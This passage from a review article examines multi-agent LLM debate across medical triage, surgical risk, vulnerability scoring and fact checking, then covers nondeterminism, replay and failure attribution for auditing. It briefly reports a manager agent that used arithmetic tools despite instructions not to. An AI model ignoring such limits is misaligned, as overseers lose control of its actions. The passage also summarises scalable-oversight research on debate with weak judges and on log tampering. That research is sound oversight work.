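| Three agents, vote only | 33.2% | 25.0% | 8.2% |
| Three agents, two-round debate and vote | 43.8% | 16.8% | 27.0% |

Adding a fourth agent made almost no difference. Debate did worse despite having a larger budget. The roles probably caused part of the drop in accuracy, since they took the model away from the task it had trained on, and accuracy had already fallen when the agents voted without discussion. Discussion then shifted the errors from too little urgency to too much. In an emergency department, too little urgency delays care for a sick child, while too much uses up staff and beds.

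The nurses' ratings are also imperfect. When doctors reviewed 100 of the cases, they agreed with the nurse in 74. A debate that corrected a nurse's mistake would count as wrong, but such mistakes can't explain all of the result. If those 100 cases are typical, nurses and doctors differ on 26% of cases, so a system that disagrees with nurses on 43.8% must disagree with doctors on at least 17.8%. The single agent could in principle match the doctors perfectly or do much worse than the debate, and we can't tell which from the nurses' ratings.

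The decision rule can also determine which errors a system makes. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, two models separately screened messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The system caught 29.7% of the messages that needed flagging when a flag from either model was enough, but only 1.8% when both models had to flag a message. The models did not debate, but a debate system that raises an alarm only after reaching consensus could miss serious cases in the same way.

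### Predictions with known outcomes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, studied emergency surgery for a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The task was to estimate each patient's risk of stroke, brain haemorrhage, paralysis of the legs or coma after surgery, and the researchers could compare these estimates with what happened to the patients.

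Agents in the roles of surgeon, anaesthetist and neurologist each gave a probability and a reason. A supervisor agent led the discussion until the probabilities were within 0.1 of one another or 17 rounds had passed, then averaged them. The baseline was the surgeon agent alone. Li and colleagues tested both systems with and without background statistics that compared earlier patients who had complications with those who didn't.

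The table gives results for 230 patients, about 30 of whom had a complication. The AUC is the chance that a system assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient with a complication than to one without, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Background statistics | AUC, one agent | AUC, discussion | Brier, one agent | Brier, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.653 | 0.746 | 0.145 | 0.106 |
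| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.143 | 0.109 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.703 | 0.784 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.109 | 0.088 |

Discussion improved every figure, but none of the four AUC gains was statistically significant. In a later group of 120 patients, the AUC rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly for DeepSeek-V3 with background statistics. There were so few complications that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

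Forecasting 13% for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.113. Three of the four single agents scored worse than that, even though all four ranked patients better than chance. Discussion brought both DeepSeek-V3 systems below 0.113, while GPT-5 without background statistics stayed just above it. But averaging three forecasts tends to lower the Brier score even without discussion, because some of the errors cancel out. Li and colleagues did not test a condition in which software averaged separate forecasts from three agents, so the conversation may not have contributed to the improvement. The compute budgets also differed greatly, since single agents were compared with discussions of up to 17 rounds.

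Background statistics alone raised GPT-5's AUC by 0.11. Discussion raised it by less, whether or not GPT-5 also had the statistics. A random forest, a conventional statistical method trained on the same hospital's records, reached an AUC of 0.786. When the researchers limited every system to the 15 most useful variables, the random forest reached 0.831, compared with 0.812 for GPT-5 with discussion and statistics.

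### Severity of software vulnerabilities

Security teams rate vulnerabilities with CVSS, a standard that combines eight judgements into a score from 0 to 10. The judgements include whether an attacker needs an account and how much data an attack could expose. Researchers can compare an agent's ratings with published expert ratings, which gives them a large reference set but still no outcome to check either set of ratings against.

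The early evidence favoured discussion. In *EvalSVA*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had several agents rate vulnerabilities from the code changes that fixed them. On the four judgements about how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 73.1% for Python code, from 67.2% to 74.7% for Java and from 60.9% to 76.5% for C++. Groups of two or three agents did best.

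Most of the Python gain came from a single judgement, attack complexity, which CVSS rates as either low or high. GPT-4 alone rated it correctly 19.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and discussion raised this to 55.7%. Without this judgement, the average gain is 6.4 points instead of 13.7. Accuracy this far below chance probably reflects a consistent error, such as misreading the scale, which a clearer prompt might have fixed without discussion. Wen and colleagues compared their system only with a single response, not with a vote.

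The advantage largely disappeared when *CoSA* (2026) tested one version of this method on five newer or smaller models. Each agent read the previous agent's reply, and the last agent decided. The table gives the share of vulnerabilities for which each system chose the right overall severity level.

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
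| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 27.4% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 15.5% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 84 vulnerabilities. If so, Qwen's gain is six vulnerabilities, and the two losses are one vulnerability and two. The agents changed 11.9% of Claude's individual judgements without making its severity levels any more accurate. With GPT-4.1, they changed only 1.3% while using more than twice the tokens.

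Collecting more evidence improved accuracy, although adding more agents did not. A small model trained on past ratings chose the right level 41.3% of the time when it saw only the vulnerable function, and 47.2% when CoSA's software also collected evidence from that function's callers and the functions it calls. Whether an attacker can reach a flaw over a network often depends on code elsewhere in the project, and agents that all read the same function can't provide that information.

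### When critics only lower the score

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal had opposing agents challenge the severity scores of vulnerabilities that had survived earlier review. The agents lowered the score in 8 of 9 cases. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 of 9 would fall about 2% of the time, so the tendency to lower scores is probably real.

Lowering a severity score is an improvement only if the original score was too high. Suppose the agents cut a score from 7.4 to 6.4, which moves the flaw from "high" to "medium" severity. If 6.4 is correct, the team avoids an unnecessary emergency, but if 7.4 was correct, users may wait longer for a fix to a dangerous flaw. A program that subtracted one point from every score without reading any code would have lowered all nine, so the number of lowered scores doesn't show whether the agents judged severity more accurately.

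Agarwal describes the first scores as overclaimed. There is some reason to believe this, because the procedure uses advocates that argue for each flaw, and in the first OpenSSL campaign the agents gave a score of 5.9 to a flaw that didn't exist. But Agarwal doesn't list the scores before and after the change or compare them with scores from outside experts, which would show whether the average error fell. A stricter test would include flaws scored too low, since a critic that responds to evidence should raise those scores.

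### Social norms and factual claims

Debate did better in an experiment on etiquette. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. For each story, a model had to classify a character's behaviour as following local norms, breaking them or doing neither. Two models answered, commented on each other's answers once and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2 27B, decided.

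The researchers tested all 21 pairs of seven small models. After the exchange, the models' accuracy was on average 7.05% higher in relative terms, or about five percentage points, than when they answered alone. The gain was smaller against a stronger baseline in which each model reflected on its own answer. Both debaters beat that baseline in only nine of the 21 pairs.

When the larger model, Gemma-2 27B, settled disagreements, the final answer beat self-reflection in 20 pairs. But Gemma-2 27B scored 79.2% by itself, and only two of the debating pairs matched that. A developer who can run Gemma-2 27B would therefore usually do as well by asking it directly.

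All of these scores come from models that had the relevant social norm in their prompt. Adding the norm raised the seven small models' average accuracy from 48.6% to 66.9%, a gain nearly four times as large as the gain from debate. As with the loan, supplying the missing fact helped more than adding another opinion.

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, applied opposing roles to checking claims. One model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a judge model rates each argument's strength and picks the more persuasive one from each opposing pair. The software adjusts the strengths to reflect these choices and combines them into a probability that the claim is true. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, and its supporting and attacking arguments end up with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4. The formula for a single pair then gives

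$$0.5+(0.7-0.4)(1-0.5)=0.65$$

Since this is above 0.5, the system labels the claim true. (The paper's own example reaches 0.8 from these strengths, which its printed formula doesn't reproduce.)

Wadhwa and colleagues tested the method on 500 claims from each of three datasets, covering medical exams, general reasoning and common misconceptions. They report that it outperformed asking a model directly, asking it to reason first, and an earlier argument-tree method. In the main comparison, each claim had one supporting and one attacking argument, so the "tournament" was a single match. Neither side replied to the other.

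The method did substantially better when Llama 3.3 70B judged other models' arguments than when each model judged its own. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this to less bias in favour of the model's own work, but a stronger judge may also get more of the answers right by itself. The final probability depends on which argument persuades the judge, and Hao and colleagues found that plausible false arguments can also persuade a model.

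### Debate before a judge

These systems use a judge to reach an answer. Irving and colleagues' older proposal instead uses debate to help a weak judge supervise stronger agents. Two studies from 2024 shaped what researchers expect of that proposal. In one of them, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

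*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the debaters and judge had the same information. This fits the theory that messages help most when they carry evidence the reader lacks.

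The debater's private access to the text also makes the successes harder to interpret. A debater that quotes the decisive sentence has given the judge new information, and the quotation might have worked just as well without an argument around it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Kenton and colleagues themselves noted that this access limits how well such experiments can test the benefits that theory predicts. The 2026 study used the same debater with different judges and recorded each judge's beliefs and accuracy on the topic before the debate. Debate led human judges to correct their views but did not do the same for weaker AI judges.

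*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable finding about AI judges. The two findings may be compatible, because a judge's rulings could be useful as training rewards on average even if the judge seldom abandons a mistaken belief. The paper also notes that AI judges' known biases, such as preferring longer answers or answers in a particular position, apply to debates. A bank or hospital that wants an AI judge to rule on a disputed rating can't assume that the judge will benefit from the arguments as a person would.

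The software around the judge can also change the result. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), switching to a structured debate can alter a judge's accuracy about as much as switching to a larger model. But such a change is hard to interpret unless the software records ties, abstentions and replies it couldn't read. If it treats an unreadable ruling as a tie and then picks the first answer, accuracy can rise or fall even when no argument has persuaded the judge.

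## Why a debate does not run the same way twice

Someone who doubts a risk rating or a judge's ruling might start by running the debate again with the same software, question and instructions. The new run will almost always have different wording, and it may have a different number of rounds or a different result, which makes it hard to check the original run by repeating it.

### Sources of variation

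At any temperature above zero, sampling can make the outputs of two calls with the same prompt differ from the first token on. Developers who run their own model can fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes only these choices, and the probabilities behind them can still shift slightly from one run to the next.

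A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because computers round numbers as they add them. In standard computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1, so the order of the steps affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers even at temperature zero. The same request may therefore get a different answer depending on how busy the server is.

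The company asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

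Besides batching requests, servers save their computations for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way, as prompts in a debate often do. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse alone could change the answer when requests were sent one at a time at temperature zero.

Most of these numerical differences have no visible effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they barely matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a lot between 0.2 and 0.8. A critic's verdict is therefore most likely to change when agreeing and objecting are about equally probable. An auditor is also most likely to want to check these close cases.

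The model itself may change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may release a new version under the same name without telling users. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help users notice such changes, but users can't use it to restore the old version.

Tools add further variation. A search may return new pages, or a test may depend on the time of day. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that small differences in tool results can lead an agent to take different steps even when the software always picks the most likely token.

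Finally, agents that run in parallel may finish in a different order each time. If the software pastes their replies into the next prompt in the order they arrive, that prompt can differ even when every reply is the same. Three agents can finish in six orders, so two exchanges allow 36 combinations.

### How different words produce a different graph

In the three-agent, three-round debate described at the start, the text in the nine boxes of the execution graph varies between runs, but the arrows between them stay the same. In many other systems, what happens next depends on the text. A verdict can determine whether another round runs, who speaks, and whether an agent edits the work.

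Suppose a critic can agree with a review, which ends the loop, or object in one of two ways, with or without evidence. The loop stops after five rounds even if the critic still objects. There is one way for the critic to agree in the first round, two ways to object once and then agree, four ways to object twice and then agree, and so on. Another 32 sequences contain five objections. The total is

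$$1+2+4+8+16+32=63$$

These sequences are not equally likely. Suppose the critic agrees 50% of the time, objects with evidence 30% of the time and objects without it 20% of the time, regardless of its earlier verdicts. Half of all runs would then end after one verdict, but two runs on the same code would follow the same sequence only about 29% of the time. If the main agent edits the code and a second loop follows, the two loops together have $63^2$, or 3,969, possible sequences. The second loop may also review different code in each run, so even identical verdicts could refer to different faults.

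A run can repeat in the ways that matter even if its wording changes. Suppose each of nine calls repeats its decisive content, such as its answer or verdict, 95% of the time. If the calls vary independently, the whole run repeats with probability

$$0.95^9=0.63$$

If each call independently has a 95% chance of repeating, a 50-call run has an 8% chance of repeating. For a nine-call run to repeat 95% of the time, each call would have to repeat 99.4% of the time.

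Real variation probably clusters in difficult cases. If calls always repeat on the easy half of the questions and repeat 90% of the time on the hard half, the average is still 95% per call, but nine-call runs would repeat only 39% of the time on the hard questions. *ContractBench* (2026) found this kind of clustering in a test of agents at temperature zero with a simulated clock. Eight of its 33 tasks produced most of the variation between runs, and the rest hardly varied.

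### Measurements of agent systems

In 2025, IBM researchers Fournier, Limonad and David gave the sum 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 to a multi-agent system 290 times to see how its path through the system varied (*Agentic AI Process Observability*). The agents ran Llama 3.3 70B. One was supposed to break the sum into steps, another to calculate with arithmetic tools, and a manager to delegate the work without using the tools itself. In most runs, the manager used the tools anyway. The model also sometimes added parentheses to the sum, which led the calculator to call a tool for evaluating them.

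The researchers distinguish branches that a developer intended from accidental ones. They recommend removing the manager's tools in the code to stop it from calculating, since the written instruction had not worked. The same weakness could affect a debate protocol that exists only as a prompt, such as Adversarial Review in Qiu and Gill's test on SWE-bench Verified.

Larger experiments show how these differences affect results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs. Each setup's best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not shrink the gap. One setup solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so the outcome varied between attempts on over a third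 of the tasks.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a framework for building websites. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

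This variation also affects comparisons between methods. Across the 12 setups, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Adversarial Review led a single agent by 3.6 points on the same benchmark. If each score came from one run with the same 1.5-point standard deviation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

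Some variation between runs is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. Similarity between runs, where 1 means identical, was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the details sent to the tools. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. Agents succeeded 90.2% of the time when their tool order was most consistent and 61.2% when it was least consistent, while differences in the details had no clear link to success. An auditor comparing two runs should therefore worry more about a missing step than about a rephrased one. When two runs in the study diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time, but the runs averaged only about two or three tool calls, so this is weak evidence about long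 debates.

A judge can score the same transcript differently each time. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model judged the same stored runs three times, and the standard deviations of the two tested agents' overall success rates were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Rerunning the agents gave similar figures, 1.21 and 0.70. These deviations are small because each success rate is an average over many tasks. On a single expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. An auditor usually has to explain one decision, so variation on a single task matters more than variation in the average.

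The final decision can also hide differences in how an agent reached it. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 runs on simulated compliance alerts and errors in financial data. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the data errors, but it called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. When a trade record had a negative price, the model decided to quarantine it in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

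Even the 84% may overstate how consistent the decisions were. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's reply, it recorded "quarantine" by default and didn't mark these cases in the logs. Khatchadourian also shows that agreement falls as the number of runs increases. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match with 73% probability, but eight runs will all match with only 43% probability.

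### Three kinds of replay

Developers use "replay" for three procedures that provide different evidence.

| Procedure | What runs again | What a match shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing stored outputs | Nothing | What the log contains | Whether the log is complete and genuine |
| Re-running the code with stored model outputs | The software that passes messages, counts votes and stops the debate | That this software turns these outputs into this result | Whether the models would give the same outputs again |
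| Calling the models afresh | The software and the models | That the result can recur under present conditions | How the original run reached it |

Stored outputs are enough for an auditor to read what the agents wrote, as long as nobody has altered the log. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that signs and timestamps each run so that an auditor can detect later changes. But the auditor can't tell from the signature whether the record was accurate or complete when the software signed it. By default, the agents keep running if the recorder has an error, which protects their work but could leave gaps in the log.

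Re-running the code on stored answers can uncover faults in the software around the models. In Du and colleagues' second sum, two agents answered −293 and one answered 19. An auditor who ran the code on those answers again and got 19 would know that the software had miscounted the vote.

Replay works only if the software has no hidden inputs. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires a record of every model reply, tool result and outside input, and of the order in which agents acted. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) matches each stored reply to the full request that produced it. Its strict mode also detects code that reads the current time, which a more permissive replay would allow. *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds that a successful replay shows consistency with the recorded conditions, not that the outside world is still the same.

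Stored outputs are also of limited use for working out what would have happened if an agent had written something else. Once an auditor changes a message, the next prompt is different and the log contains no reply to it. The software must then call the models again, so the rest of the run is a new sample.

Calling the models again can expose a forged log only if they give the same output each time. On Martin Monperrus's website, *reproducible agent trajectory* argues that a reproducible run would let people detect a log that someone made up afterwards. A replay that uses stored outputs can't do this, because invented messages replay as well as real ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model replayed exactly when it had a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. For hosted models, its software reports how often the actions match and does not guarantee an identical run.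 Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls running a hosted model again "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

### What the remedies cost

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes a program that records everything an agent exchanges with outside services, then plays it back with no network connection. All 250 replays across five workloads matched the originals, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%, as one would expect when a program returns stored replies instead of waiting for live ones. These results show that the recorder works, but not that the models are consistent. The recordings also contain any confidential material in the prompts and tool results.

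Making the models themselves repeatable takes more computing time. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with its improved method for repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the slowdown from 61.5% to 34.35% in SGLang, a program for running models. However, *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that those speed tests ran without reusing saved computations, so they don't show the slowdown in ordinary use. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method. *LLM-42* therefore proposes generating text the fast way and verifying it afterwards.

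Making models repeatable can also leave them with nothing to debate. Three copies of a model give the same first answer if they receive the same prompt at temperature zero and the server removes all numerical variation. Developers can avoid this by giving each agent its own fixed seed and a higher temperature. A low temperature can reduce accuracy too. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, although another was unaffected.

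Fixing the structure of a debate takes fewer resources. With a cap of $R$ rounds, the critic in the earlier example has $2^{R+1}-1$ possible verdict sequences, so reducing the cap from five rounds to two reduces the number from 63 to seven. If the software always runs exactly two rounds, the graph has the same shape every time, but the system uses unnecessary tokens on easy cases and can't continue with hard ones. Stopping after two rounds may lose little on short questions, since Ferreira and colleagues found little improvement after the first exchange.

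A fixed speaking order removes the variation that comes from which agent finishes first. If agents reply in parallel, the software has to wait for the slowest one before pasting the replies in order. If they take turns, the same agent speaks first in every run and can anchor the others. A random order would average out this bias across runs but make the debate less repeatable.

Execution lineage is a more ambitious way to fix the structure. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) ask developers to declare in advance which steps feed which others. The software then computes an identity for each step $v$:

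$$k_v=h(\sigma_v,\;x_v,\;\{k_u\})$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the step's specification, $x_v$ is its input, $k_u$ identifies each step that feeds it, and $h$ is a function that combines these into a short code. If the code is unchanged, the software reuses the stored output. Otherwise, it reruns that step and every later step that depends on it.

Rosen and Rosen tested this on a policy memo about remote medical care, with three runs per condition. When they changed a document about staff recruitment that had no bearing on the memo, their system, Lineage, left the memo exactly as it was. An ordinary agent rewrote the memo every time and added recruitment material in two of the three runs. An ordinary agent that was told what had changed added the material in all three. Lineage used 382 input tokens, and the ordinary agents used about 11,700.

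When the researchers changed the criteria behind the memo's recommendation, every system updated the memo correctly, but only lineage kept the intermediate documents fully consistent with it. Lineage took 73.6 seconds, while the ordinary agents took 38.7 and 31.1. Lineage had one advantage in this comparison, because only it received a list of which documents depended on which.

The method fits debate poorly because developers must specify the graph in advance, and a debate's graph may depend on its verdicts. Developers could treat a whole debate as one step, so that changes to unrelated documents would not affect its result. But if the software had to rerun that step, it would produce a new debate. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that open-ended exploration may still work better in an unconstrained loop.

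*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting agents vary freely between two fixed points and accepting the result only if it meets conditions set beforehand. In its example, an agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment program. Two runs produce different code that passes every test, and the process can accept either. A third run uses an unapproved software library, so the process rejects its code. An auditor would need the starting point, the log and the test results, but not an identical second run.

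Mandl and colleagues haven't tested the approach, and they note that it protects only what the conditions cover. If nobody has specified whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, two accepted programs can treat the same customer differently. They also describe an experiment by Dhage, where several restrictions on agents had mixed effects on repeatability. Most setups became fully repeatable only when software also validated the agent's plan before the agent called any tools. A debate about code can end in such tests, but the rating from a debate about credit risk can be checked against little except human judgement. If another model makes the final check, that check can also vary.

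### Auditing a distribution of runs

An auditor could instead accept that runs differ and study many of them. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues for studying the range of models' outputs rather than forcing models to be deterministic. This approach is useful for learning how a system usually behaves. If a lending debate rates the same company as high risk in 80 of 100 runs, the bank learns that its rating depends partly on chance and might send such cases to a person.

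The number of runs depends on what the auditor wants to find. To be 95% sure of seeing a path that occurs with probability $p$, Fournier and colleagues require enough runs $n$ that

$$(1-p)^n<0.05$$

An auditor needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a path that the debate takes 5% of the time, and 299 runs for a path it takes 1% of the time. Estimating how often an evenly split verdict goes each way, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, takes about 385 runs. Anthropic gives the average cost of a code review as $15–25, so 385 reviews of a single change would cost about $5,800–9,600. An auditor could afford that for a few important cases but not for every change.

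Comparing the average performance of two versions of a system also takes many runs, because random differences between runs mix with the effect of the change. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement on their benchmark takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) instead replays the same recorded agent proposals under different limits on what the agent may do, to keep this randomness out of the comparison.

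A result can be consistent across runs and still be wrong, just as ten agents agreed on a flaw in OpenSSL that didn't exist. An auditor also has to decide what to compare across runs. If Khatchadourian had compared only the decisions, the three runs on the negative trade price would have looked identical.

Repeated runs are least helpful for explaining a particular past decision. If a company asks why a bank refused its loan, the bank needs to know which facts and objections its agents discussed that day. A hundred new debates can show that refusal was likely, but the agents may refuse the loan for different reasons in those debates. The bank therefore has to keep the original record, even if it also reruns the debate to find out how typical the decision was. In Khatchadourian's experiment, when decisions changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs with empty lists of tool results,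 which removed the evidence needed to investigate the change.

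## Tracing a debated conclusion to its causes

A bank that keeps the full record of its agents' debate over a loan application can read every message and still not know why they refused the loan. The record shows which text went into each prompt, but not which part of it changed the model's reply.

### What a complete trace leaves open

The parts supplier's estimated chance of default might have risen from 4% to 20% because a critic misread the supplier's file. Suppose the file states that the largest customer's contract renews in March, but the critic writes that it ends in March. Another critic repeats the claim, the analyst agent raises its estimate, and all three agents cite the contract in their closing messages. An auditor who starts from those messages finds three agents agreeing on a false claim, and has to go back to the file to learn that the first critic introduced it.

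*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar case from a real log. The agents had to find which US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. A program correctly printed Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. A graph of which outputs fed into which steps would be accurate but would not show the error, because the agent did receive the right result.

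*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can also look more at fault than the one that caused the failure, because they inherit its mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can carry on silently after an early bad decision, which then becomes visible only many steps later. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails.

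The number of possible influences on a reply grows quickly with the number of agents and rounds. If five agents debate for three rounds and the software keeps the full history, each prompt in the last round contains ten earlier replies. The reply to that prompt may have drawn on any combination of those ten, which gives 1,024 possibilities.

A message can influence the result without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution provenance, the full graph of how a run unfolded, from evidence tracing, which keeps only the links showing what supports or contradicts a claim. The critic's misreading belongs in the execution graph because it helped raise the estimate, but it should not appear as support in the evidence trace because the file contradicts it.

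The analyst's own explanation doesn't establish why it changed the estimate either. The analyst may cite the contract even if any firmly worded objection would have had the same effect. Hao and colleagues' agents often adopted a peer's answer without having read any argument for it.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a wrong result. The usual test comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which defines an error as decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps proceed correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, the failure is attributed to the earliest one.

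Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Part of the gap between agent-level and step-level accuracy arises because a debate has more steps than agents. In a debate with three agents and three rounds, a random guess picks the right agent a third of the time and the right message a ninth of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the agent, because the same agent speaks more than once. An auditor needs the step to know what went wrong, though the agent's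 name may be enough for developers who want to replace a weak agent.

Newer methods do much better. BLADE reads a failed log in three passes. It first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. It then takes up to two likely sources for each step and checks whether the agent used them faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or fixed one. Finally, it reads the whole log with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which can be one the earlier passes did not flag. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,228 failed runs, including the 184 from 2025. The errors arose naturally in some sets and were planted by researchers in others.

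| Failed runs | Agent, BLADE | Step, BLADE | Step, one reading of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, natural errors | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Automatically built teams, natural errors | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Magentic-One, planted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| DyLAN, a debate system, planted errors | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| MetaGPT, a software pipeline, planted errors | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |

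With each set weighted equally, BLADE averaged 66.8% accuracy in identifying the agent and 57.6% in identifying the step. The last column shows results for the same underlying model reading the log once, much like one of the 2025 methods. This single reading found the step in 24.1% and 50.0% of the natural failures, so most of the improvement since 2025 probably came from better models rather than the new procedure.

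Planted errors seem to be far easier to find than the natural ones that an auditor of a working system faces. In the table's two entries for Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, BLADE found 80.9% of the decisive steps when researchers had planted the error but 31.0% when it arose naturally. The length of the runs may explain part of this difference, since accuracy on the planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps.

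BLADE also had a small advantage on debate logs. Its score is consistent with identifying the mistaken step in 86 of 152 runs, compared with 80 for a single reading of the log. It tied with a simple binary search, which repeatedly narrows the mistake's location to one half of the remaining log.

Knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but adding checks on how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this. A flagged misuse is still weak evidence of the cause in natural failures. In the 184 runs from 2025, only 11.9% of the decisions that BLADE flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step.

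All of these tests begin with a run already known to have failed. A bank reviewing a refused loan doesn't know whether the refusal was a mistake, and a method built to find the source of an error will identify one even when the debate was sound.

### From a claim back to its evidence

Other tools help a person check a conclusion without assigning fault. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its session into a graph. The program copies the messages, commands and results exactly. A model then groups these records into units of work and draws labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to a table, a test or a changed file.

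In one of two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions treat missing nodes, added a guard and wrote another test for it. The graph shows which test covered which behaviour, while the final code shows a single function and a passing test run.

The model that draws the graph can group records wrongly or draw a false "supports" link, so the interface keeps the original records available. Kim, Miao and Liu did not measure how often the links were right or whether they helped reviewers find more errors. Each session also had only one working agent. In a debate, the model drawing the graph would have to decide which of several similar messages supports the conclusion, and that is much of what the auditor wants to find out.

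Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works from the wider field and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from a source through an agent's actions to a claim. They gathered these works by following citations, so they could have missed one.

### Seals and signatures

A link between a claim and its evidence is of little use if someone can change either one later. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attach to each claim a receipt that records where the claim appears in the agent's output, the exact passage it cites, the version of the source and the events that came before. A hash, a short code that changes if the underlying text changes, links these items.

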